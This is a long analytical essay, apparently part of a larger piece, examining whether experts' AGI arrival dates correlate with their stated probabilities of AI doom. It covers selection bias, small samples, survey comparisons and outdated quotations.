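- Musk's p(doom) comes from early 2024. In April of that year he expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, so 2025 is a better match than 2026.
- Roose's years are for companies claiming to have AGI, which is a good reason to leave him out.
- Critch's 2028 is a 75% date. If his probability rises evenly from 20% at the end of 2025 to 80% at the end of 2029, his median is the end of 2027.
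- Kokotajlo gave his 70–80% in April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out. Its rough median of 2028 was for a superhuman coder and not for AGI, but it is closer in time to his p(doom).

| Change | Nine people | Twelve people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +0.62 | −0.04 |
| Top of each p(doom) range | +0.67 | −0.01 |
| Musk at 2025 | +0.65 | −0.02 |
| Roose left out | +0.58 | −0.08 |
| Kokotajlo at 2028 | +0.56 | −0.18 |
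| Critch at 2027 | +0.46 | −0.10 |
| Critch at 2027 and Kokotajlo at 2028 | +0.37 | −0.26 |

Switching from midpoints to upper ends makes very little difference, because most people keep their place in the order. Correcting two of the dates, for reasons unrelated to the result, has a larger effect and lowers the correlation among the nine from +0.62 to +0.37. The choice of people matters more here than any of the corrections, since the correlation is positive among the nine in every row and zero or negative among the twelve.

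Newer statements could change the second column again. By January 2026 Altman was saying that AI was already beginning to surpass human-level AGI. Changing his date from 2029 to 2026 turns the −0.04 into +0.13. The two ends of the table have not changed. According to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026), Musk declared in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, and LeCun retorted that there weren't even fully self-driving cars yet.

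### How uncertain the result is

Suppose the nine people were a random sample from some larger population of experts. The usual way to get a 95% interval for a correlation *r* is to convert it to a quantity that behaves more like a normal distribution:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

For *r* = 0.62, *z* is about 0.73. The standard error of *z* for a rank correlation is roughly √(1.06 / (*n* − 3)), which is 0.42 for nine people. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a *z* between −0.09 and 1.56, which converts back to a correlation between about −0.1 and +0.9. For the twelve people, the same steps give a correlation between −0.6 and +0.6.

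Shuffling gives a similar result. Randomly reassigning the nine p(doom) figures among the nine people would produce a correlation of at least 0.62, positive or negative, about 7% of the time.

A sample this small could easily miss a modest relationship. Suppose the true correlation were −0.25. The number of people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

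3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.255)² ≈ 123

where 0.255 is the size of *z* for a correlation of −0.25. A rank correlation needs a few more. With nine people, the chance of detecting it is only about 10%. Even if all 39 people in the encyclopedia table had given a usable AGI date, the chance would be about one in three.

These calculations also assume that each person formed an opinion independently, but many of these people know one another. Legg and Hassabis co-founded DeepMind. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI, where Amodei and Kokotajlo later worked. Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, and Mowshowitz is on its board.

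When people copy from one another or learn from the same few arguments, the second person's answer adds less information than the first one's did. In the extreme case, nine people who all repeat one friend's figures amount to a single opinion. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with an effective sample size:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*)

Here *m* is the number of people in each circle and *c* is how closely members of a circle resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Nine people in three circles of three, with *c* at 0.5, count as 4.5 people. The formula is for averages, but the effective sample for a correlation shrinks by a similar amount if members of a circle resemble each other on both figures. With an effective sample of 4.5, the interval around +0.62 would cover most of the possible range, from about −0.7 to nearly +1.

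Nobody knows what *c* is for these people, and it may be lower for some than for others. Critch says in his post that he isn't "really deferring to others" about when AGI will come. He says years of private forecasting practice make him confident that his view isn't an echo chamber effect, though people in an echo chamber might say the same.

### Company leaders, safety researchers and sceptics

Of the twelve people, Musk, Mostaque, Amodei, Legg, Altman and Hassabis have founded or run AI companies. Critch, Krueger, Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz research or write about the dangers of AI. LeCun, who has also founded an AI company, is sceptical of both imminent AGI and doom, and Roose is a journalist.

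Among the original nine, the positive correlation comes mostly from the difference between the company leaders and the safety researchers. The four company leaders have a median date of 2027 and a median p(doom) of about 22%. The four safety researchers have a median date between 2030 and 2031 and a median p(doom) of 75%. Each of the researchers gives a higher p(doom) than any of the leaders. The two groups resemble the confident builder and the pessimist who expects AGI later, both described in the previous section.

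The positive correlation disappears within each group. It is exactly 0 among the four company leaders because Mostaque, who has the earliest date and the highest risk estimate, offsets the other three. It is −0.63 among the four safety researchers, where Critch has the earliest date and the highest p(doom), while Mowshowitz has a later date and the lowest p(doom). Adding Altman and Hassabis to the company leaders changes that group's correlation to −0.72, but this figure depends on a guess that both rank lowest for risk.

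This is known as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in a whole population can vanish or reverse within each of its parts. The overall correlation of +0.62 would mislead someone who wanted to know whether a safety researcher with short timelines is likely to be more worried than one with long timelines. The table can't answer that question either, because four safety researchers are far too few. If their risk figures were randomly reassigned among them, a correlation of −0.63 or lower would occur one time in four.

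Including the sceptics moves the overall figure in the other direction. LeCun and Ng are far from both groups because they expect AGI late and are unworried about doom. Adding them therefore creates a negative relationship, in which later dates go with lower probabilities of doom. The overall figure depends on how many company leaders, safety researchers and sceptics a compiler includes, and there is no natural proportion of each.

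### A poll that asked everyone both questions

A survey avoids many of these problems by asking everyone the same questions. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the existential risk field, asked attendees about risk and timing. They published figures for the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

For the risk question, attendees gave the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The question didn't mention AI, so an answer could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The median was 25% and the answers ran from 5% to 95%. Attendees also gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median was 2033 and the answers ran from 2027 to 2045. Some attendees said they would have given earlier years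 for computer work alone, since the definition also covers physical jobs such as building and barbering.

The correlation between the two answers was −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to give a somewhat higher risk. The risk question's deadline can't explain much of this. Everyone's median date for AGI was at least 55 years before the deadline, so even the people with the latest dates presumably thought AGI would very probably come in time to count.

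With 59 people, the 95% interval runs from −0.48 to +0.01, which barely includes zero. A correlation of −0.25 means AGI dates account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates, so plenty of attendees gave early dates and low risks, or the reverse. If the true correlation is −0.25, a poll of this size would detect it slightly less than half the time.

Another result is consistent with this. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more of the field's resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. But the question was about priorities, not probability, and someone may want to spend less on a danger because others already spend a lot on it.

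Critics objected to the organisers' description of the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. One called the group "heavily selected for belief alignment" and guessed that it represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The same critic pointed out that the organisers had polled attendees after giving them memos by prominent members of that group. Another critic listed several other schools of thought, including academic machine learning researchers and the campaigners around PauseAI. An attendee replied that about half of the schools listed had been decently represented.

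An organiser accepted that the event had selected for certain views, but thought it likely that many attendees had answered the survey before reading the memos and that many had already thought about the questions. If the memos influenced people, the 59 answers contain less information than 59 independent answers, and the true interval is wider than the calculated one.

The selection applies to dates as well as risk. One reader of the results argued that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to work on AI safety, and so are unlikely to become leaders in it. The poll is therefore closer to a survey of safety researchers than to one of all experts, and its weak negative correlation has the same sign as the one among the four safety researchers in the table. People like LeCun and Ng were presumably not polled, and adding them would probably have made the correlation more negative,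 as it did for the nine.

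## Who speaks, who is asked and who is listed

The correlation among nine public figures was +0.62, and adding two sceptics made it negative. The result therefore depends on how people get into the table. A person has to form an estimate and be willing to state it. Usually someone also has to ask for it, someone has to quote it, and a compiler has to list it. All of this has to happen twice for a person to be listed with both a doom probability and an AGI date. People drop out at each step, often for reasons connected to their views. This creates a selection effect, meaning that the people listed aren't a fair sample of the people the list is taken to represent.

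### Forming a number

Many people who work on AI have probably never worked out a p(doom). Severin Field found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that many highly skilled machine learning experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, based on thousands of free-text survey answers, concluded that human extinction wasn't what worried most AI researchers. The person who sorted most of the answers found their concerns "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. Such researchers may give a percentage when surveyed, but they are unlikely to volunteer one on a podcast.

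With AGI dates, the filtering starts when people choose a career. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to specialise in AGI. Its evidence comes from predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The median AGI researcher in that collection gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers gave dates several decades earlier than outsiders did, though the samples were small.

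AGI researchers, who gave the early dates, also made many of the predictions. They made 13 of the collection's 41 statements since 2000, while other AI researchers made 16, futurists 6 and everybody else 6.

Expertise could produce the same pattern, because AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it. AI Impacts accepts this and treats the gaps between groups as an upper limit on the bias. It also argues that most of any bias should be in the smaller group, since a few optimists who leave a large field for a small specialism can determine the specialism's average while hardly changing the large field's.

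This is still a standard caution, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists it among the weaknesses of expert surveys. But the broader group of researchers hasn't been more accurate. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reports in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its review of forecasts, that published AI researchers thought in 2022 that AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027. It could do so by 2024 at the latest. On that question, at least, adjusting the forecast towards the wider field's view would have made it worse.

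### Being willing to say it

Surveys that publish answers without names offer a check on public statements, because people may not want their name attached to their estimate. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations. Both were about the chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", in the first question because of too little technical safety research, and in the second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied, with a median answer of 20% to the first question and 30% to the second.

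Michael Aird, who then kept a database of public estimates, found these answers surprisingly high. He had expected them to be near the middle of the roughly 15 comparable estimates in his database, but they would have ranked about fourth highest, although most of those estimates came from people at the same organisations.

Bensinger suspected that the more optimistic members of this small field had been more likely to publish a number. He argued that someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a careful scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. People with high estimates may also fear starting a panic, or being accused of it, and may not want to do the work of defending an unusual view. Chance could matter too, because there were so few public estimates. If the first people to publish happened to be optimists, they might have encouraged other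 optimists to publish and discouraged pessimists from doing so.

Another researcher described feeling this pressure. In an earlier survey they had given 65% to things they expected reputable colleagues to put at 10%, and they worried about making themselves or their community look odd. They had also noticed themselves giving lower chances of transformative AI within ten years when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. If some people tone down both the risk and the chance of transformative AI soon for the same audience, and others don't, the cautious speakers will give later dates and lower risks, which makes the correlation between the two more negative.

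Aird was not convinced that publicity explained the gap, because three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran the most comparable of the three in August 2020. Its 75 participants gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Their question included deliberate misuse of AI, which Bensinger's second question did not, so the answers should have been higher than the answers to his.

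The two teams discussed several possible reasons:

- MIRI staff were unusually pessimistic, and made up 19% of Bensinger's respondents who named an employer but only 2% in the other survey. This can't explain everything. Without MIRI staff and people who named no employer, the median for Bensinger's second question was still 26%.
- Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list of percentages to choose from, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger thought this made low answers look normal.
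- Bensinger's respondents may have known that he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high. Some had probably followed the online argument that led him to run the survey.

Two anonymous surveys of overlapping groups, nine months apart, therefore differed by a factor of two to three. With that much noise, we can't measure how far publicity alone lowers people's figures. Bensinger had also misjudged his colleagues in the other direction in 2017, when he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 people he could check (58%) did so.

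Money and careers also affect what people are willing to say. Predicting AGI within a few years helps a company leader raise funds, and giving a high p(doom) helps a campaigner recruit members. An employee who gives a high p(doom) may upset their employer. Critics of the whole subject have a reason to give no number. Those described in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* think that speculation about the far future distracts people from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

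People's stated views can match their jobs without any dishonesty, because the views may have led them to the jobs. Someone who thinks AGI is near and manageable has a good reason to start a company, and someone who thinks it is near and deadly has a good reason to campaign against it.

80,000 Hours advises against ignoring company leaders, though it finds them easy to dismiss as people with a product to promote. It says they have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic. The charity guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, perhaps by only a few years. These are better reasons to trust their dates than their risk estimates, because early access to next year's model helps more with predicting what AI will soon be able to do than with judging whether people can control systems that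 nobody has built.

### Being asked

Most people in the lists gave their number because an interviewer asked or because an event made it topical. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and published a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post spread much further after Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the risk of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and CBS News ran the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

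Reporters then looked for other well-known people to comment on the subject. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Neither remark contains a percentage or a year, so neither can go in a numerical list. Axios added well-known estimates that Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei had given earlier.

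The reaction also showed other employees what might happen if they spoke. Anthropic was weeks from going public, and Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing. Coxon, who spoke while leaving, had less to lose.

Employees who don't want that kind of attention can speak as a group. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, neither of whom is in the encyclopedia table. The statement warns of a "real risk" that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it, but gives no probability. Leaders of AI companies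 don't always play down the danger either. After Coxon's resignation, several chief executives also called for a slowdown, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

The burst of attention shows in the table's dates. Of the 30 dated entries, four are from the seven weeks starting with Hubinger's statement, and only one, from the live streamer Destiny, is from the previous eight months of 2026. The four are from Hubinger, Geoffrey Irving, Scott Aaronson and a software engineer known as 15, who gave under 1%. Two of the four statements came up in discussions of AI's new results in mathematics, not of Coxon's resignation. The news that autumn therefore added both worried and unworried people to the table, but it favoured those with an existing audience or a connection to the events.

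### Being quoted and listed

Early AGI dates are also more likely to spread. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People who expect human-level AI within a decade find it more urgent than people who expect it in a century, so they talk about it more, and publishers may prefer their books. People also tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share, which favours unusually late dates as well as unusually early ones.

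Compilers can introduce a bias even when both sides speak. Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test (pass for human in conversation) by 2029. An early version of the MIRI collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's. The bias is subtler and harder to fix when some people never state their dates. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will describe it, and a reader can record their dates, but the others will leave it out, and nobody will know they had a date in mind.

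AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and found that the statements had earlier median dates, by less than ten years on "a very rough estimate". That gap is modest for dates around the middle of the century, but it would be large for the near-term dates in jessicata's collection. If publicity made every date five years earlier, the rank correlation with p(doom) wouldn't change, because the dates would stay in the same order. Leaving people out of the collection could change it.

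Attention can also make one forecast seem like a consensus. In an online discussion of AI forecasts, one participant said that *AI 2027* had its own website, elaborate animation and a video about it, so outsiders would naturally assume that AI safety researchers in general expected AGI between 2027 and 2029. Another defended giving early dates more coverage, because AGI arriving soon would require action now, but wanted similar projects about later dates.

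Compilers make the final choice of whom to list. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a set of charts about possible AI futures, leaves out any p(doom) that its makers couldn't trace to the person's own words. A separate band quotes some of the people whom a purely numerical list would omit because they have spoken about the danger without giving a number.

Comparing a list with a survey gives an estimate of the combined effect of these choices on p(doom). The median of the 39 entries in the encyclopedia table is 17.5%, which is Amodei's entry, if we take the midpoint of each range, the bound of each one-sided figure, and Hinton's considered view. Leaving out Altman, Hassabis and Holden Karnofsky, as the coding rules suggested earlier would require, raises the median to about 19%. Also replacing Hinton's considered view with his independent impression raises it to about 24%.

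*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the main survey for comparison, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 among people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Globaia gives their median as 10%, double the 2023 figure. The increase may be smaller than it looks. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey used four versions of the question, and one already had a median of 10%, while the usual answer was 5%.

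| Group | Figure | Outcome and period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 39 people in the encyclopedia table | 17.5% | each speaker's own |
| 44 people working on AI risk, 2021 | 20% and 30% | drastic loss of future value, no deadline |
| 75 people working on AI risk, 2020 | 10% | existential catastrophe, no deadline |
| 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | 10% | extinction or similar, no deadline |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | 3% | extinction by 2100 |
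| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 0.38% | extinction by 2100 |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. They and the tournament's AI experts estimated the probability that a narrowly defined outcome would occur by a set date, which partly explains why their figures differ from the others.

The people in the encyclopedia table gave higher figures than AI researchers in general, but not higher than Bensinger's group. Using the same midpoints and bounds, 28 of the 39 entries (72%) are at 10% or above. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave figures that high, depending on the wording. The table clearly doesn't represent AI researchers as a whole, though it is hard to attribute the whole difference to selection, because the people in it used their own definitions of doom and some spoke years apart.

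Opinion in the field may also have moved since December 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. People who give quite different probabilities of doom could share that policy preference.

### Having both figures on record

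The encyclopedia table lists Yudkowsky at ">95%", but he has given no date that a compiler could safely pair with that figure. He explains why in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a long imaginary dialogue with other forecasters. He argues that people can sometimes foresee that a technology will arrive, but almost never when. Some people foresaw nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, he writes, but not that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. Even two years before each arrived, others were saying it would take another 50 years.

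For AGI, he thinks the date depends on three things:

1. how much computing power is available, which people can plot on a graph and extrapolate;
2. how fast knowledge about building AI grows, which is much harder to measure;
3. how much computing power AGI would need at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

If any one of these is unknown, the forecast is unreliable. His example is a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could calculate when the world would end without knowing today's minimum. He concludes that "timing this stuff is just plain hard."

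In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky does call a well-known forecast with a median of 2050 too long, and he has made the same criticism of an estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus. Someone defending him in an online discussion conceded that he hadn't put a number on "too long", but argued that a person can think a forecast is wrong without claiming any special ability to predict when AGI will arrive.

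His missing date is connected to his p(doom). Someone nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, whenever it came, doesn't need a date to argue against building it. Someone who thinks the outcome depends on how much safety research is finished first has more reason to estimate one. Conversely, someone who expects AGI in 2100 may say so freely but never bother to estimate the danger.

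In a small sample, one missing person can change the correlation a lot. Adding Yudkowsky to the nine pairs in the previous section would have lowered it from +0.62 to +0.26 if he had named 2026, as Musk did, or raised it to +0.73 if he had named a year after 2035.

### How silence creates a correlation

Selection can create a correlation where none exists. In an invented population of 400 people, half expect AGI soon and half expect it late. Half of each group give a high p(doom), so each combination has 100 people and the correlation between expected date and p(doom) is 0. Only some of them speak in public, and the table shows three possibilities.

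| View | Everyone | Speakers, case A | Speakers, case B | Speakers, case C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soon, high risk | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Soon, low risk | 100 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Late, high risk | 100 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Late, low risk | 100 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| **Date-risk correlation** | **0** | **+0.21** | **−0.55** | **0** |

With only two possible values for each figure, the rank correlation is

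(late-high × soon-low − late-low × soon-high) / √(late × soon × high × low)

where each term is a number of speakers. Case A has 25 late and 70 soon speakers, of whom 60 give a high risk and 35 a low one. The correlation is therefore (20 × 30 − 5 × 40) / √(25 × 70 × 60 × 35) = 400 / 1,917, or about +0.21.

Case A could arise from the incentives described above. Company leaders talk about AGI coming soon, campaigners talk about danger, and people who expect neither have little to promote. Nearly everyone who publicly gives a late date is then speaking because they are worried, so late dates go with high risk estimates. Case B could arise if speakers are chosen as they are for a televised debate. Producers invite people who expect AGI soon and fear it, then look for opponents who reject both claims, which leaves out people with mixed views.

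In case C, expecting AGI soon doubles a person's chance of speaking, and so does giving a high risk. Two-thirds of the speakers expect AGI soon and two-thirds give a high risk, compared with half of the population in each case, but the correlation between the two is still 0. A list can therefore be badly wrong about how worried people are and still be right about whether more worried people expect AGI sooner.

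The general rule uses the odds ratio, which is the odds of a high p(doom) among people who expect AGI soon, divided by the same odds among people who expect it late. If *s* is the share of each group that speaks, then

odds ratio among speakers = odds ratio in the population × [*s*(soon-high) × *s*(late-low)] / [*s*(soon-low) × *s*(late-high)]

Selection preserves the odds ratio only if the fraction equals 1, which means that

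*s*(soon-high) × *s*(late-low) = *s*(soon-low) × *s*(late-high)

In case C both sides are 0.04, so the odds ratio stays at 1. In case A the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.06, so the odds ratio falls from 1 to a third. In case B the sides are 0.12 and 0.01, so it rises to 12. When people pass through several filters, the share of each group that remains is the product of the shares that pass each filter. Two filters that both break the rule can therefore cancel each other out or make the distortion worse.

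Selection can also hide or exaggerate a real correlation. Suppose the 400 people were split 125, 75, 75 and 125, in the order of the table. The true correlation would be −0.25, the same as in the February 2026 poll of 59 people. Among those who spoke, the correlation would be about +0.01 at the speaking rates in case A and −0.70 at the rates in case B.

To correct for this, a compiler would need to know how often people in each of the four groups speak in public. A list of public statements can't provide that because it omits everyone who stayed silent. Researchers could find out by surveying people for both figures and asking whether they had ever stated either in public.

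## Old quotations and changed minds

A list of public statements also mixes figures of different ages. Some are stale, meaning that the speaker has since revised them or that they are too old to assume they are current. Of the 39 entries in the encyclopedia table, five date from 2026, 11 from 2025, seven from 2024, six from 2023 and one from August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The other nine have no date. As of early December 2026, the median age of the dated entries is about 21 months.

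### Wrong dates

Some entries are older than their listed dates. The table dates Shane Legg's 5–50% to 23 May 2025, but its source is the 2011 interview. An editor retrieved the page on that day in 2025, and somebody apparently entered the retrieval date as the date of the statement. The 15-year-old figure therefore appears almost a year newer than Geoffrey Hinton's, which is from June 2024.

Marc Andreessen's entry has the same error on a smaller scale. It is dated 19 June 2024, the day an editor retrieved a New Yorker article published that March. The entry for Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, is off by only two days.

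An estimate's date can also come from an article that repeats an older figure. Toby Ord's 10% is dated October 2023, from a news story, but he published that estimate in *The Precipice* in 2020. Correcting Legg's date and moving Dario Amodei's back to October 2023 is enough to raise the median age to two years.

Some undated entries, such as Elon Musk's and Roman Yampolskiy's, are easy to date from their own references, which are from 2024.

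### How fast AGI dates move

A forecaster can change direction more than once in two years. FutureSearch tracks the forecasts of 13 people and the forecasting site Metaculus, along with its own forecast. It uses one definition of AGI for all of them, AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans, and admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some.

From 2023 to early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier, though the researcher Tamay Besiroglu was an exception. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated moved to an earlier date. Many of the forecasts quoted at the end of 2025 would therefore have given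 later dates than the same forecasters gave a few months before or after.

Forecasters can change their dates within months. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly earlier.

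Less than three months later, the team's forecasts jumped. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development, and put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

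The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) had called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". Earlier in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly arrive as early as 2027. He attributes the change to three months of debating the question and watching AI's progress in mathematics.

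Not everyone moved that far. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the economist Ege Erdil has a median of 2040 for full automation, consistent with his forecast from 2025.

Even a new statement can lag behind the evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the November updates but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own acceleration. FutureSearch's author similarly says that forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will update next, but he feels that he almost can.

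Forecasts in large surveys have also changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that can do every task shifted earlier by 13 years, and the date for machines that can do every occupation shifted earlier by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116.

### Whether risk estimates move too

Few people have published a p(doom) twice and explained the difference, but the blogger Liam Robins has. In Robins (2025), *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, he assigned a probability to each item in the "Doom Train", Liron Shapira's list of 11 claims that contradict the case for doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "Superalignment is a tractable problem". These probabilities gave him an "inside view" of the risk, based only on the arguments.

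Robins then multiplied this figure by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters expected little danger, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. Together, these factors cut the risk to 9% of his inside-view estimate.

Fourteen months later, Robins (2026) gave a much higher estimate in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. He quotes his earlier estimate as 3.38%, but a copy of the first post has 2.76%. The difference comes from the inside view, which is 30.63% in the copy and 37.5% in his later account, while the multiplier is the same in both. He may have corrected the post after publishing it, so even a careful author's old figure can depend on which copy a compiler finds.

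| | 2025, as quoted later | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of AGI by 2040 | 85% | 95% |
| Inside view of doom | 37.5% | 42.22% |
| Inside view, if AGI comes by 2040 | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| Published p(doom) | 3.38% | 17.42% |

The third row gives the chance of doom if AGI arrives, calculated by dividing the inside view by the chance of AGI and assuming no doom without it. This estimate barely changed. Robins had become less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness, but more confident that people could stop a rogue AI, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. The rise in his inside view therefore came almost entirely from expecting AGI sooner.

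Most of the fivefold increase in Robins's published p(doom) came from a new method. He dropped two of his three adjustments and replaced the third with a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% to his own inside view. Under his old method, the 2026 inside view would have given only 3.8%. His estimated chance of AGI by 2040 also went up, and a compiler could easily mistake that for the cause of the increase in p(doom).

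Paul Christiano's figures cover a longer period, and his dates changed much more. The October 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano* gives his timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, the same percentages he had given Kokotajlo in 2022. In November 2026, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

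His short-term risk estimate has clearly risen. If he had spread the 15% evenly over the years to 2030, about 2% would have fallen in the first year. Multiplying that by the 22% chance of takeover he gave in April 2023, which assumed somebody built powerful AI, gives a first-year takeover risk of less than half a percent.

Christiano's conditional estimate seems to have changed much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises it as a 50% chance of a disastrous end if developers press ahead as fast as they can. The nearest figure from 2023 is Christiano's 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future. The definitions differ, and the 50% is Mowshowitz's paraphrase.

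Christiano's changed estimates are a test of Kokotajlo's 2022 argument that shorter timelines should raise p(doom). Christiano's timelines have since become far shorter, and his conditional estimate appears to have risen only slightly. But he may have become more optimistic for other reasons, which would hide the effect of having less time to prepare.

Other changes are harder to connect with AGI dates. According to a footnote in the encyclopedia table, Dan Hendrycks's figure of over 80%, from December 2023, was up from about 20% two years earlier. He isn't in jessicata's collection, so the lists can't show whether his AGI date also changed. Estimates can also fall. A reader of *My AI vibes are shifting* complained that its list of changing risks didn't explain why the total had dropped from 5% to 1%.

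### What mismatched ages do to a correlation

Old AGI predictions would not affect a rank correlation if everyone had since shifted their predicted dates by the same amount. They can distort it when people have shifted by different amounts or were quoted at different times. Two forecasters who have always agreed can appear to be years apart if one was quoted before they both changed their minds and the other after.

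Suppose these errors are random, so that they have nothing to do with a person's views or with each other. They make the recorded figures more spread out, but don't make dates and risks rise or fall together any more than they did before. A correlation measures how much two quantities vary together relative to how much each varies separately, so the extra spread pulls it towards zero:

recorded correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of dates × reliability of p(doom) figures)

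Reliability is the share of the variation in the recorded figures that reflects real differences between people's current views. It is 1 if there is no error and 0 if all the variation is error. The recorded correlation between dates and p(doom) is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.6 for dates and 0.5 for p(doom), that multiplier is the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55, so a true correlation of −0.5 would appear as about −0.27.

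Random error also increases the number of people a study needs. At these reliabilities, a true correlation of −0.25 shrinks to −0.14, and the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting it rises from about 123 to more than 400, roughly ten times the number of entries in the encyclopedia table. Nobody knows the real reliabilities, and the formula is exact only for the Pearson correlation, though a rank correlation usually shrinks in a similar way.

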